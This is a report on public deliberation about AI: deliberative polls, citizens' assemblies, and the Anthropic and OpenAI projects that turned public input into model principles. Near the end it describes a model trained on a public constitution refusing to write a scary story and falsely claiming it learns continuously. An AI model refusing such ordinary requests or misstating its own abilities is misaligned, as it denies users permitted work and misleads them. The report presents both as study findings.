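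Participants favoured humanlike agents that respond to emotional cues, and wanted to know when an agent was doing so. They also accepted agents that remember earlier conversations, but preferred to opt in. Stanford CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* reports that, unlike in 2023, sex made no consistent difference to the ratings. The statement that people will feel less lonely with AI lost approval, whereas a similar statement about chatbots had gained 10.6 points in Spain and 7.6 in Germany the year before. The countries and the technology had both changed, so it is hard to explain the difference.

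In November 2025 Cohere, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft joined Meta in an Industry-Wide Forum with 503 participants from India and the United States. The participants were happy for AI agents to do repetitive or low-risk tasks but wary of letting them handle medical and financial ones. According to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, they became more open to these if an agent had to get approval before finalising anything. The Global Dialogues survey had found much the same.

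Participants also preferred agents that adapt to a user's culture, but they wanted the agent to ask about it rather than infer it from location or language, according to Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*. Asking would help the daughter whose views differ from her father's, since an agent that guessed from their address would treat them alike. Neither summary includes the size of the majorities.

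A separate Meta forum that month was about AI glasses. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) reports that among the forum's 319 American participants, support for recording only when the wearer says so rose from 72.5 to 85.5 per cent, and opposition to glasses that decide for themselves rose from 54.7 to 72.7 per cent. After discussion, only 46 per cent supported glasses that choose what to record but interrupt the wearer to ask permission. People may want to approve a bank transfer without wanting a request each time their glasses could record something.

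The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab had also run a poll on legislation in October 2025. Its *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes how 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed proposals from Colorado's AI law, with control groups of 273 and 67 people, respectively. The law covers software that helps make decisions about people in areas such as employment, health care and housing, so participants considered consumers' rights and the legal duties of developers and the businesses that use their systems. Colorado passed the law in 2024 but later delayed enforcement until June 2026, and a state working group has proposed changes to it, according to Government Technology.

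Asking about an actual law gives legislators something more definite to work with than asking about AI in general. But 52 people are too few to estimate opinion in Colorado very precisely. If 60 per cent of them supported a rule, support among everyone in the state who might have taken part could plausibly be anywhere from 47 to 73 per cent.

Alice Siu, the lab's associate director, announced another Industry-Wide Forum for 2026 with more companies. No results from it appear to be public as of early December 2026.

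### Did people grow warmer because they learnt?

Participants usually leave these events thinking better of AI. In 2023 the share who thought AI had a positive impact on their lives rose from 77.6 to 81.7 per cent in Brazil, from 56.4 to 61.0 in Germany, from 65.8 to 74.6 in Spain and from 49.8 to 54.4 in the United States. The share also rose in all five countries in 2024, by between 1.1 points in South Africa and 11.8 in Turkey. Among Americans in the 2025 sample, it started much lower, at 38.2 per cent, and rose to 47.2.

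Meta takes the changes in participants' views as evidence that talking to one another and to experts helped them understand the proposals and their trade-offs. Chang and colleagues likewise point to gains in knowledge, with correct answers about hallucinations rising by 7.4 to 20.5 points. Because "don't know" answers to the factual questions fell as correct answers rose, the researchers infer that people were learning something new more than correcting false beliefs.

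People learnt something, but that may not be why they grew warmer to AI. Germans gained about 11 points on average across the five factual questions and Brazilians about 4, yet both warmed to AI by between 4 and 5 points. Across the four countries, learning more didn't clearly go with liking AI more, though four countries are too few to settle the matter. Much of the learning was also about vocabulary. In the forum on AI glasses, the share who could describe "frontier AI" rose from 51.2 to 78.7 per cent, while the share who knew what kind of data language models use rose only from 12.0 to 13.4 per cent.

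Participants may also have warmed to AI because they tried it. The share who had used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot rose by between 7 and 12 points during the 2023 forum, which Chang and colleagues attribute to curiosity. Someone who has a good first experience with a chatbot may think better of AI regardless of what the experts said. The published comparison with the control group covers the 36 proposals but not the question about AI's impact, so it is also unclear how much of the warming the forum caused.

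The setting could also affect what participants conclude. They spent a pleasant weekend discussing AI at a technology company's invitation, on a platform moderated by software. In the forum on AI glasses, 20 per cent agreed that the platform sometimes tried to influence the group's opinions, though more than 90 per cent said it gave everyone a chance to take part. Enjoying each other's company probably influences participants less online than in person, since Gelauff and colleagues say they haven't managed to reproduce the friendliness of shared meals and coffee breaks.

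A generally more favorable view of AI can't explain every change in opinion. The people whose view of AI improved in 2023 also became less willing to let it secretly use their past conversations, and more of them agreed that chatbots replicate biases in their training data.

Participants changed their minds individually, in different directions. If a good mood had simply raised everyone's ratings by a point, they would have stayed in the same order, from the most sceptical to the most enthusiastic. Goyal and colleagues measured how far that order held with Kendall's tau, which equals 1 when every pair of people stays in order and falls as more pairs swap places. Tau was lower among participants than among controls on 93 per cent of the 2023 questions.

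Participants may still have followed a persuasive neighbour rather than a good argument. In a 2021 deliberation with 617 participants at American colleges, groups that voiced more support for a proposal moved further towards it, and this link was stronger when speakers supported their points with examples and anecdotes. Raising new points made no comparable difference. That suggests reasons have some influence. However, the study was observational, and a vivid anecdote can persuade people without being representative.

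Learning and argument probably explain much of the shift towards consent, but the evidence doesn't show why people grew warmer towards AI in general. A convenor could find out more by adding a group that spends the same weekend on the same platform discussing an unrelated topic, such as housing. If its members also came away thinking better of AI, the briefing on chatbots couldn't be the reason.

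## What do citizens' assemblies ask for?

Members of a citizens' assembly write their own recommendations, whereas participants in a deliberative poll rate proposals that the organisers have written. An assembly's recommendations therefore also show which subjects its members thought worth raising. One of the best-documented assemblies on AI met in French-speaking Switzerland in November 2025. The AI Center at EPFL, the federal technical university in Lausanne, convened it with the University of Geneva. Demoscan, a Swiss association that specialises in selecting people by lot, designed and ran it.

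### From 7,000 letters to 40 members

The Federal Statistical Office supplied 7,000 random addresses of people aged 16 and over. The organisers invited all of them to fill in an online questionnaire about AI and to say whether they could spare four days for an assembly. According to EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), 734 people answered (about 10% of those invited) and 177 of them volunteered (about 2.5% of those invited). The organisers then drew 40 members.

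| | Respondents (734) | Volunteers (177) | Members (40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| University education | 44.0% | 49.2% | 37.5% |
| On the left (0 to 3 out of 10) | 25.8% | 27.3% | 29.7% |
| On the right (8 to 10 out of 10) | 11.2% | 6.8% | 8.1% |
| Living in the canton of Vaud | 17.3% | 26.6% | 22.5% |

Volunteering skewed the group towards people with a university education and, more strongly, away from people on the political right. Of the roughly 323 respondents with a university education, 87 volunteered (27 per cent), compared with 90 of the other 411 (22 per cent). About 11 of the 74 respondents on the right volunteered (15 per cent), compared with a quarter of everyone else who gave a political position.

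The organisers corrected for this with a weighted draw, which gives people from under-represented groups a better chance of selection. Seats went to 15 of the 87 university-educated volunteers (17 per cent) and 25 of the other 90 (28 per cent). The draw brought the university-educated share below that of the survey respondents, probably because the organisers aimed to match the population's share and university-educated people had been more willing to answer the letter.

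The draw did less to correct the political imbalance. The right regained only part of the share it had lost, and the left moved further from its share among respondents. But only 37 members gave a political position, and three of them were on the right. If one more of the 37 had been on the right, its share would have been 10.8 per cent, close to its share among respondents.

Weighting can correct only for traits that the organisers include in the draw. If half the people at every level of education distrust AI, and they volunteer half as often as the others, only a third of the volunteers will distrust AI. Picking more volunteers without degrees will not change that share. The Swiss organisers had asked all 734 respondents how they felt about AI, but they balanced the draw by canton, sex, age, education and politics. The members also voted regularly, and few were unemployed. People who never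 vote may want different things from AI.

The survey gives some idea of opinion before the assembly. Respondents were split on AI's effect on society, with 37 per cent positive and 31 per cent negative. They agreed much more about disclosure, with 90 per cent thinking AI systems should always tell users that they are dealing with a machine. Universities were trusted to develop and use AI responsibly by 57 per cent, technology companies by 10 per cent and social media companies by under 2 per cent.

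### Four days in November

- 1 November: Members talked about why they had come and how they used AI, and agreed on rules for the discussion. Marcel Salathé, who co-directs the EPFL AI Center, explained how AI works and what data, computing power and energy it needs. Two members of parliament, from the Centre party and the Greens, discussed regulation and Switzerland's dependence on foreign technology. Members then worked in groups on the messages they wanted in the report's preamble.
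- 2 November: After an exercise on equal participation and more talks by experts, members wrote down the issues that mattered to them and voted on them. This left eight clusters of issues.
- 15 November: Members reduced the eight clusters to five issues, merging some and dropping one as a separate subject. Five groups each took an issue and set objectives for it.
- 16 November: The groups drafted proposals, some for society and some for politicians. The whole assembly debated them, settled disagreements by vote and edited the wording on a large screen.

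The organisers count 20 proposals, although the English version of the final list numbers only 19. The main ones are:

- On the state's role, create a federal office for AI and secure long-term funding for research.
- On access and education, teach people of all ages about AI, and spend more on sports clubs, scouts, theatre and other activities that bring people together.
- On work, tax providers whose AI causes lasting job losses, and pay for retraining.
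- On traceability, introduce a label for human-made work, and let authors refuse to have AI use or modify theirs.
- On responsible practice, pass legislation with an independent audit body to check compliance, and set up a federal task force against cybercrime.

The survey respondents wanted machines to be identified as machines, whereas the assembly's label would have people certify that their work is human. That may make sense if members expected machine-made text and pictures to become the norm, but the report doesn't explain their reasoning.

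In its proposal on research, the assembly recommended that the state fund EPFL and Apertus, among others. Apertus is a language model from researchers at EPFL, ETH Zurich and the national supercomputing centre, according to EPFL AI Center's *AI, good servant, bad master*. EPFL also convened the assembly, and an EPFL professor described Swiss AI projects to its members, which may have influenced the recommendation. However, members rated EPFL's neutrality 9.8 out of 11, and the survey suggests that many people trusted universities beforehand, so members might have asked for this anyway. The recommendation would be better evidence of what the public wants if someone else had convened the assembly.

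### Statements about humanity

The preamble is more philosophical than the proposals. Its slogan is "AI, good servant, bad master", and it says AI must serve human beings and everyone should be free to choose whether to use it. It urges people to keep human friends and "avoid humanizing AI", and opposes letting AI make decisions in people's place.

No session on the published agenda asked what makes humans distinctive or what is essential to them. Members started from their own uses of AI and their reasons for coming, and still ended up defending friendship and free choice. This is some evidence that people will raise human nature even if the convenor doesn't open with it. But the talks on AI may have influenced what members said, because in Santoro and Monin's experiments just mentioning AI's progress led people to rate relationships as more essential to being human.

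The preamble is also weaker evidence than the proposals. Members agreed on the wording of each proposal together, whereas the preamble summarises remarks they made at the end. The report gives no vote on the preamble's statements, so it is unclear whether all 40 members wanted people to avoid humanizing AI or only a few said so.

Several of these values are missing from the list of proposals. No proposal gives people a right to avoid AI, limits what AI may decide by itself or mentions humanlike chatbots. The list does address friendship, with money for clubs and local events. Members tried to make human company easier to find, which might help the man whose phone doesn't ring more than changing the chatbot's wording would.

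The preamble advises everyone not to humanize AI, but it doesn't make clear whether a chatbot may tell a user "I care about you". The advice could mean that companies shouldn't have chatbots say this, or only that users shouldn't believe it. In Meta's 2023 forum, majorities in four countries accepted a chatbot that is as humanlike as possible if the user is informed. The Swiss members never voted on that question, so the two results may not conflict.

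### Belgium's three weekends

The Belgian government held a similar panel between February and April 2024, during its presidency of the Council of the European Union. The presidency's *A Citizens' View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU* (2024) reports that the organisers sent 16,200 letters and received 1,170 positive replies, a rate of 7.2 per cent, compared with 2.5 per cent in Switzerland. Belgians could sign up by phone or post as well as online. Members received 320 euros, and the organisers arranged child care.

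To help correct for self-selection, the Belgian organisers sent half the invitation letters to people in less favourable social and economic circumstances, who volunteer less often. Even so, people with no more than lower secondary education made up 17 per cent of the panel, short of the 22 per cent target. The organisers also deliberately over-represented young people, many of whom were about to vote in a European election for the first time, and 23 of the 60 members were under 25.

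The panel had three broad questions to answer: how AI should develop in Europe, what risks and opportunities it brings, and what European governments and companies should focus on over the next five years. Members first tried out 15 AI applications and said what they thought of them, and then chose their own themes. Three dropped out along the way. The others approved nine key messages almost unanimously:

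1. AI should help people at work without replacing them.
2. Schools and public campaigns should teach people to deal with AI.
3. Europe should rethink taxation and resist monopolies.
4. Governments should invest in AI for research.
5. Decisions about AI should take its environmental costs into account.
6. The law should treat deepfakes, which are realistic fake images or recordings, as a high risk.
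7. The EU should invest more and defend its values.
8. The EU should lead the way to global agreements.
9. People should stay involved in important decisions, and human contact should survive.

One member objected to making polluters pay for AI's environmental costs, because it is hard to say whether the polluter is the user or the developer. Another said the panel didn't know enough about the economy to treat it as a separate subject. According to the report, members did not reach a fully developed view on the economy, and they asked for a separate panel about it.

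Members answered the same questionnaire at the start and end. Their average trust in AI rose from 2.6 to 3.8 out of 5, and their worry about it fell from 3.5 to 2.8. Agreement that AI threatens employment fell from 2.9 to 1.5, although the panel warned of lost pay and rising unemployment in its message on work. Perhaps members came to think governments could prevent this. Trust in the European institutions hardly changed.

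The organisers say these figures "clearly confirm the transformative nature of citizen panels", though they acknowledge that the figures apply only to this panel. They had no control group, and trying out 15 AI applications may itself have made members more trusting. The Swiss members also reported a more favourable view of AI afterwards, as participants in Meta's forums had.

### Smaller panels and narrower questions

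The People's Panel on AI had eleven members from across England. In late 2023 they spent a week attending public events around the British government's AI Safety Summit and following the summit itself. *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 5* (Davies, 2023) lists their seven recommendations, which include a global governing body for AI, a training fund that employers would pay into, and something like a flight recorder for AI models. The recorder would protect companies' trade secrets in normal times, but companies could share its contents openly when something went wrong.

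Other convenors have asked about a single use of AI. In Ireland, a jury of 24 people met between September and December 2024 to discuss AI in health care. Their 25 recommendations rest on the belief that AI should always work alongside humans, according to The Irish Times' *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector* (2025). RTÉ reports that the jury also wanted an independent regulator, a commissioner and a five-year national strategy.

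The German state of North Rhine-Westphalia held a larger assembly between April and June 2026. Its 78 members considered how digital technology and AI can help people live independently in old age, even if they are ill or need care. Mehr Demokratie's *Citizens' assembly recommends care chatbot* (2026) describes their main idea, a chatbot that would answer any question about long-term care and let people send applications straight to the right agency or insurer. Members also insisted on local contact people, such as neighbourhood nurses. They wanted minimum standards for care apps, and widespread use of robots in nursing homes to relieve the staff.

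These are more practical than most of the Swiss proposals, partly because the question was narrower. But participants were asked how AI can help, not whether old people want it to. Someone who thinks a nursing home should have no robots would have had to reject the premise before making a proposal.

In Snohomish County, Washington State, 40 residents spent three weekends considering how their local government should use AI. They approved 35 of more than 50 proposed recommendations, according to New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*.

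AI has also become one topic among many in broader assemblies. About 150 people from all 27 EU countries have given the European Commission 23 recommendations on strengthening democracy, according to The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy*. Some people want larger-scale assemblies devoted to AI. An Irish parliamentary committee recommended a national one, according to Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens' Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and Landemore (2026) proposes a global one in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*.

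### Which values recur

The Swiss, Belgian and English groups all had broad questions, which makes them the easiest to compare:

| Value | Switzerland, 2025 | Belgium, 2024 | England, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI should serve people | Limits on what AI decides alone (preamble only) | People involved throughout decisions such as loans and diagnoses | A shared vision of AI that meets human needs |
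| Openness | A label for human-made work | Labels for AI-made images, and EU access to training data | A flight recorder for AI models |
| Public understanding | Courses for all ages | AI in school curricula, and public campaigns | Awareness-raising in schools, homes and workplaces |
| Fairness to workers | A tax on providers that cause lasting job losses | Training, perhaps funded by a robot tax | A training fund with employers' contributions |
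| A public voice | Citizens help to assess the national strategy | A further panel on the economy | The panel continues |

Participants in Switzerland, Belgium and North Rhine-Westphalia brought up human contact. Those in Belgium wanted the time that AI saves to go to patients and pupils, and those in Germany hoped robots would relieve overworked carers. Valuing human contact can therefore be a reason to use more AI in caring work, provided that staff spend the time saved with people and managers don't simply cut their jobs.

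Other ideas came from only one of these three groups. Only the Belgians proposed an environmental label for AI systems, though the English panel complained that the summit week had paid too little attention to climate. The Belgians were also the only group to discuss war, and they wanted responsibility in war to stay with humans. Only the Swiss warned against humanizing AI, which is the statement most relevant to companion chatbots.

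### Are the answers too general to use?

People sometimes complain that assemblies produce generalities nobody could oppose, and there is plenty of evidence for this. For example, the English panel recommended that everyone involved act "with transparency at all times", and the Swiss wanted "healthy, responsible and ethical use" of AI.

Only one of the 19 numbered Swiss proposals is clearly specific enough for an inspector to examine an AI system and tell whether it complied. That proposal would let authors refuse to have AI use or modify their work. The members also proposed an audit body, but they left others to set the criteria it would check systems against. England's flight recorder comes close to being specific enough, but the panel didn't say what it should record.

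The Belgian report contains at least six ideas that pass or nearly pass:

- AI-generated images carry a label.
- Developers get permission before using artists' work.
- Anyone making a deepfake of a person asks that person first.
- The EU can inspect the data used to train a model.
- An app shows its environmental score before people download it.
- AI doesn't prescribe medicine by itself.

Most of these come from lists of "avenues to explore" under the key messages. Members approved each message as a whole, so the report doesn't show how many supported a particular avenue.

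The Belgian organisers had discouraged this kind of detail. They suggested that members discuss how AI might develop rather than say what the EU should do, and they left technical explanations out of the discussions, partly because technical points could soon be out of date. Members still made specific demands when something bothered them. They were surprised to learn that the EU's newly negotiated AI Act treated deepfakes as a low risk, and they asked for a change to that part of the law.

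The test is also a little unfair, because these assemblies addressed their proposals mostly to governments. An engineer couldn't use a tax on providers that destroy jobs to decide how to train a model, but a finance ministry could start drafting it, and the providers would oppose it. The Swiss participants had only one day to write their proposals, after spending much of the first three days learning about AI and choosing issues.

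A specific proposal can still fail in practice. The Swiss members suggested a tamper-proof digital signature as part of their label for human work. A signature can show who signed a poem and that nobody has changed it since, but the signer could have copied the poem from a chatbot. If the English flight recorder stored conversations, it would hold everything the lonely man typed, and openly sharing its contents after an accident to protect others might expose him. Both ideas could still work, but members would have needed more time with engineers and lawyers to work out such details.

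An organizer who wants usable rules for companion chatbots could therefore add a third weekend. Members would choose their own issues on the first two, as the Swiss did. If they said that people should avoid humanizing AI, the organizer could use the third to ask about particular cases, such as whether a chatbot may have a human name or tell a user "I missed you" or "I care about you".

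## How has public input been turned into rules for a model?

Even a specific recommendation changes a chatbot only if someone puts it into the model's training or the company's behaviour document. Two projects have tried to do this with public input. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked roughly 1,000 Americans to write and vote on principles, then trained a model on the result. In 2025 OpenAI asked roughly 1,000 people in 19 countries to rank a chatbot's answers, and used the rankings to propose changes to its Model Spec.

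### Writing principles by vote

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes the first project. A survey company recruited 1,002 adults who resembled the US population in age, gender, income and region. Participants also had to have recently discussed generative AI with friends or family and read news about it, because trials without this filter attracted spam. The researchers assumed the filter would not bias the sample much, since 58 per cent of Americans knew of ChatGPT by March 2023. But many people who have heard of ChatGPT never talk about it, so the filter probably excluded many people with little interest in AI.

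Participants used a version of Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and add their own. They didn't discuss the statements. Each had to vote on 30 statements before adding any, which reduced duplicates and nonsense. They cast 38,252 votes and contributed 1,127 statements.

The researchers began with 21 statements of their own as examples of usable ones. At least nine of these reappear in the final text, some almost word for word, and the researchers had based five of those nine on Anthropic's existing constitution. This suggests that the examples influenced the outcome, though the researchers think they made little difference because only the first few voters were especially likely to see them. Participants did vote for these statements, but that doesn't show that people would have raised the same points themselves.

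Next, the researchers removed statements that were duplicates, offensive, unintelligible or irrelevant, and reworded others, leaving 275. They counted a statement as irrelevant if a new constitution couldn't bring it about. For example, they removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model had no means of reporting anything. Filtering for relevance in this way was sensible for training a model, but it meant participants could influence only how the model answers, not what the company builds or sells.

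### Group-aware consensus

If the researchers had simply kept the most popular statements, a large group could have outvoted a small one every time. They used group-aware consensus (GAC) instead. Software first sorts participants into opinion groups by how they voted, so that people who vote alike end up together. For each statement s, it then estimates the share of each group g that agrees, and multiplies the shares:

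GAC(s) = ∏ P(agree | g, s), taken over all opinion groups g

The score runs from 0 to 1. If one group never agrees with a statement, the score is 0, however popular the statement is with everyone else.

Suppose 100 people vote on two statements about companion chatbots, and the software sorts them into groups of 80 and 20. Statement A is that a chatbot should tell lonely users it cares about them. Statement B is that it should suggest people they could call.

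| | Group of 80 | Group of 20 | Everyone | GAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement A | 90% | 20% | 76% | 0.90 × 0.20 = 0.18 |
| Statement B | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0.70 × 0.70 = 0.49 |

A wins by headcount and B wins easily by group-aware consensus. (These scores leave out smoothing, a small correction that stops a handful of votes from producing a rate of 0 or 100 per cent.)

The protection depends on how the software divides people into groups. It sorts them by their votes on all the statements, so 20 people who agree with each other about loneliness but little else might not form a group. If it had split the same 100 people into two groups of 50, each with 40 of the original majority and 10 of the minority, 76 per cent of each group would have agreed with A. With the same votes, A would then have scored 0.58 and beaten B, which would have stayed at 0.49.

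In the actual project, the software found two groups, and the lowest score among the included statements was 0.723. No group's agreement can exceed 100 per cent, so every included statement had the support of at least 72 per cent of each group. A statement with equal support in both groups needed 85 per cent in each. With three groups, 85 per cent support in each would give a score of only 0.61, so a project with a different number of groups can't simply reuse the same cut-off.

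Most statements came close to this standard, with a median score of 0.70. Huang and colleagues also measured how evenly people split on each statement, and the median result matched a vote of seven to one with nobody passing. This may be a sign that the public has common ground on AI, as they believe, but many of the statements asked for things like kindness and honesty without mentioning a trade-off. Two statements that the researchers wrote themselves did include one, with the first putting the common good above individual rights and the second putting individual liberty above collective welfare. Neither gained the support of both groups.

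### From 275 statements to 75 principles

The cut-off of 0.723 depended on the number of distinct ideas in Anthropic's own constitution. The researchers counted 95 and accepted the public's highest-scoring statements until they had 95 ideas as well. They wanted the two texts to be similar enough for the same training method to work on both.

The researchers then merged similar statements by hand. Three people did this separately and settled their differences by discussion. For instance, ten statements about objectivity became four principles. The researchers wanted to keep an idea from gaining weight merely because several people had submitted it without seeing one another's versions. But Anthropic's text kept its repetitions, including six uses of "harmless". After merging the public's statements, the researchers gave every principle the same weight, so "least scary" counted as much as "as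 truthful as possible".

Finally, they reworded each statement as an instruction for comparing two answers, usually beginning "Choose the response that". This sometimes changed what people had asked for. For example, a statement that the AI should always identify itself as an AI immediately became a principle favouring the answer that "most identifies" itself as coming from an AI, with no mention of when. The timing matters because participants in Meta's forum were divided over whether a chatbot should disclose what it is once, periodically or in every reply.

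Huang and colleagues are open about most of these choices and published their data, so others can test how much each one mattered. They judged that the two constitutions share roughly half their concepts. The public's 75 principles put more emphasis on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities, and more than half of them encourage good behaviour rather than discourage bad behaviour. Anthropic's 58 principles include several on medical, legal and financial advice, and one on whether a response would be unobjectionable if shared with children.

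The two texts would also treat the lonely man differently. Anthropic's 2023 constitution favoured the answer "least intended to build a relationship with the user" and the one that avoids implying any emotion, so "I care about you" would have done badly. The public's text favours the friendliest answer, but also the one that "least leads a person on", so it could count for or against that reply. Participants gave little support to the statement that AI should have emotion, but the method turns only approved statements into principles, so this didn't produce a principle that AI shouldn't claim to have emotions.

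### Two models, two constitutions

The researchers trained one model on each text using Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of having a model judge answers by written principles. The model criticises and revises its own answers. It also compares pairs of answers and picks the one that better fits a principle, replacing choices that human raters would otherwise make. The rest of the training, including the human ratings of helpfulness, was the same for both models, so the public's principles applied to only part of the training.

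| | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge and language (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, as rated by people | 6 | 8 |
| Harmlessness, as rated by people | 0 | 22 |

The scores in the last two rows are Elo ratings, which chess players use to predict who will win. A model with a 22-point lead wins about 53 per cent of comparisons. Huang and colleagues call the models equivalent on harmlessness, although they report that this difference was barely statistically significant.

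The clearest difference was in social bias, which the researchers measured with a test called BBQ. Its questions leave out the information needed to answer them, to check whether the model relies on a stereotype. The model trained on the public's text showed less bias in all nine categories, which included age, race and religion. The researchers think the principle about access may explain the relatively large improvement for disability. Another possible reason for the lower bias is that "can't tell" is the right answer to such questions, and training on the public's text rewards admitting uncertainty. Some of the difference could also be due to chance, because only one model was trained on each text.

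On a test based on American opinion surveys, the model trained on the public's principles gave answers that were 2 to 3 percentage points less representative than the other model's, for every group from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues attribute this to its more frequent refusals to give opinions. That fits participants' request for an impartial chatbot rather than one that shared their views.

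The researchers had no direct test of whether either model followed its constitution, but they wrote prompts to bring out the differences. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model answered no and explained the evidence, while the other declined to take a view. But the public's model refused to write a very scary story about death. People who vote for an AI that isn't scary are probably thinking of a menacing machine rather than a ghost story. When asked whether it could learn new things, the public's model, which was trained to show that it learns from mistakes, replied "Absolutely!" and claimed to improve continuously. The other model correctly answered that its knowledge did not change in this way.

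In the second answer, two of the public's wishes conflict, because participants had also asked for honesty. The researchers did not ask them how to settle such conflicts and left that to the model. They suggest that future participants should see examples of a model's behaviour and discuss the principles with one another. If participants had seen the model refuse the ghost story, someone would probably have rewritten the principle.

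In its model card for Claude 3, published in March 2024, Anthropic said it had drawn on this research to add a principle on respect for disability rights to Claude's constitution.

### Ranking answers instead of writing rules

OpenAI began by funding outside experiments, giving $100,000 in 2023 to each of ten teams, including the one behind moral graph elicitation. In its January 2024 report on the programme, the company said it would form a team to bring public input into its own models. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) mentions pilot studies with around 1,000 people that led to some changes in the February 2025 version, but it doesn't identify those changes.

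OpenAI's *Collective alignment* gives a much fuller account of a study published in August 2025. About a third of the roughly 1,000 participants lived in the United States, and the rest lived in countries such as Mexico, South Africa, India and Japan. All could read English, and they did not have to read the Model Spec. Participants saw 5 to 20 messages from imaginary users, on subjects where people could reasonably disagree about the best answer. They ranked four possible answers to each message and explained their ranking.

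OpenAI then had a reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, read the Model Spec and rank the same answers. Its rankings agreed with participants' about 80 per cent of the time. If OpenAI measured agreement by comparing answers in pairs, as its later work did, guessing would score 50 per cent, and 80 per cent would mean agreeing on about five of the six possible pairs of four answers. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

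The 80 per cent figure reflects more than people's agreement with the Model Spec. OpenAI points out that the document is open to interpretation, and that the ranking model had already been trained on human preference data. The model might therefore have agreed with participants fairly often without being given the Model Spec. OpenAI could check this by having the same model rank the answers without the document, or with a deliberately bad one.

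### From a disagreement to a new rule

When participants rank replies, someone still has to infer a rule from the ranking. For example, participants might prefer "I'm a program, but I can listen" to "I care about you", even though the Model Spec seems to favour the second. They may object to a machine claiming feelings, or they may just find the second reply gushing.

OpenAI tried two ways of inferring changes to the Model Spec. In one, a reasoning model looked for patterns in the disagreements, proposed changes, and used the ranking model to see which ones brought the rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and proposed changes, and a reasoning model checked whether participants' explanations supported them. The researcher noticed some things that the automated method missed, such as people wanting ChatGPT to recognize indirect signs of suicidal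 intent. But no researcher could read the responses of a million people. The automated method also depends on which model does the ranking, because a wording that brings one model's rankings closer to the public's might not do the same for another model.

OpenAI's staff then reviewed the proposals. They considered what participants wanted, safety policy, product plans and whether the model could reliably infer a user's intent. The company says it was less likely to accept changes to rules with higher authority.

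One change it accepted concerned political persuasion. According to OwnYourAI, an AI vendor that has summarised the changes, the new wording allows political content for "an unspecified or broad audience", as long as the content doesn't exploit the characteristics of an individual or group to manipulate them. Under this rule, a campaigner could ask for a speech supporting any candidate.

Many participants also wanted to allow political content tailored to particular people. OpenAI refused because of the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale. A third proposal, to allow erotica for consenting adults, also had considerable support, but OpenAI postponed a decision on it, according to LLMBase, another summary.

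There is a good argument for the refusal. Someone who ranks four answers to one user's request sees what that user would gain from a tailored message, but not what would happen if a campaign sent out ten million of them. OpenAI makes much the same point, and adds that participants considered erotica without weighing children's safety or emotional reliance. But OpenAI designed the exercise that way. It could have told participants about those risks and asked them again. Their answer would then have been harder to set aside.

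OpenAI also did not show participants the final proposals. It acknowledges that it may have misread what they meant, and that outsiders may find it hard to accept an automated process as legitimate. Checking with participants would have been fairly easy, since 685 of them came back for a later study.

### The reasons behind the rankings

In January 2026, OpenAI released more of what participants had said. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) contains criteria for judging answers to 986 of the messages. For each message, participants rated six ready-made criteria from -10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this) and could add their own. About 15,000 criteria remained after the researchers removed unusable entries.

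Unlike an ordinary reward model, these criteria give a readable account of why people preferred one answer to another. For example, one message came from a manager who wanted to avoid hiring women without getting sued. Participants wanted the chatbot to warn him about the legal risks and not to repeat the stereotype that women are too emotional to lead. A company could disagree with either criterion, but it would know what people had asked for.

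The criteria often conflict. For a message about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, the criteria to avoid religious commentary unless the user asked for it and to include relevant Islamic context both had positive average ratings. The researchers therefore released a shorter version with up to four compatible, highly rated criteria per message. It drops both criteria for the Senegal message. Hitzig and colleagues say that this version often reflects the dominant views among participants. Like group-aware consensus, it produces usable rules by leaving out much of the disagreement.

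The full version can give one person a lot of influence. To score an answer, the researchers take each criterion it meets, multiply the criterion's average rating by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it, and add up the results. When a participant added a criterion, only that participant rated it. If they gave it a 10, it adds 10 × 1 = 10 points, the same as a ready-made criterion that sixteen people rated 5 on average (5 × 2 = 10).

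To test the scores, the researchers showed new answers to 982 people, 297 of whom had not taken part before. When two answers had different scores, individuals preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60 per cent of the time. The scores matched the crowd's combined ranking on about 75 per cent of pairs. They therefore predict a group's average preference better than an individual's. That is useful for choosing a default, but a person who disagrees with the majority would still need a way to change it.

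Hitzig and colleagues present the criteria as a tool for studying models, and stress that the criteria represent the participants' views, not OpenAI's. Publishing them doesn't commit the company to following them.

### Public input in the documents of 2026

Anthropic's current constitution, published in January 2026, shows no clear sign of input from the general public. Askell and colleagues thank 16 outside reviewers by name. Three of the Anthropic researchers behind the 2023 experiment, Esin Durmus, Deep Ganguli and Alex Tamkin, also gave feedback. But neither the acknowledgements nor Anthropic's announcement, *Claude's new constitution* (2026), mentions a survey, a public vote or an assembly. Anthropic's interviews with 80,508 users began only the month before publication, probably too late to affect the text much.

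The constitution's new form also makes the 2023 method harder to use. The earlier constitution was a list of separate principles, so researchers could replace it with another list and train a second model for comparison. The new one is 84 pages long, according to Harvard Gazette, and most of it explains Anthropic's reasons. Claude uses it to generate training material, including conversations and rankings of possible answers. A principle the public approved would have to fit into this argument, and someone at Anthropic would have to write the reasons for it.

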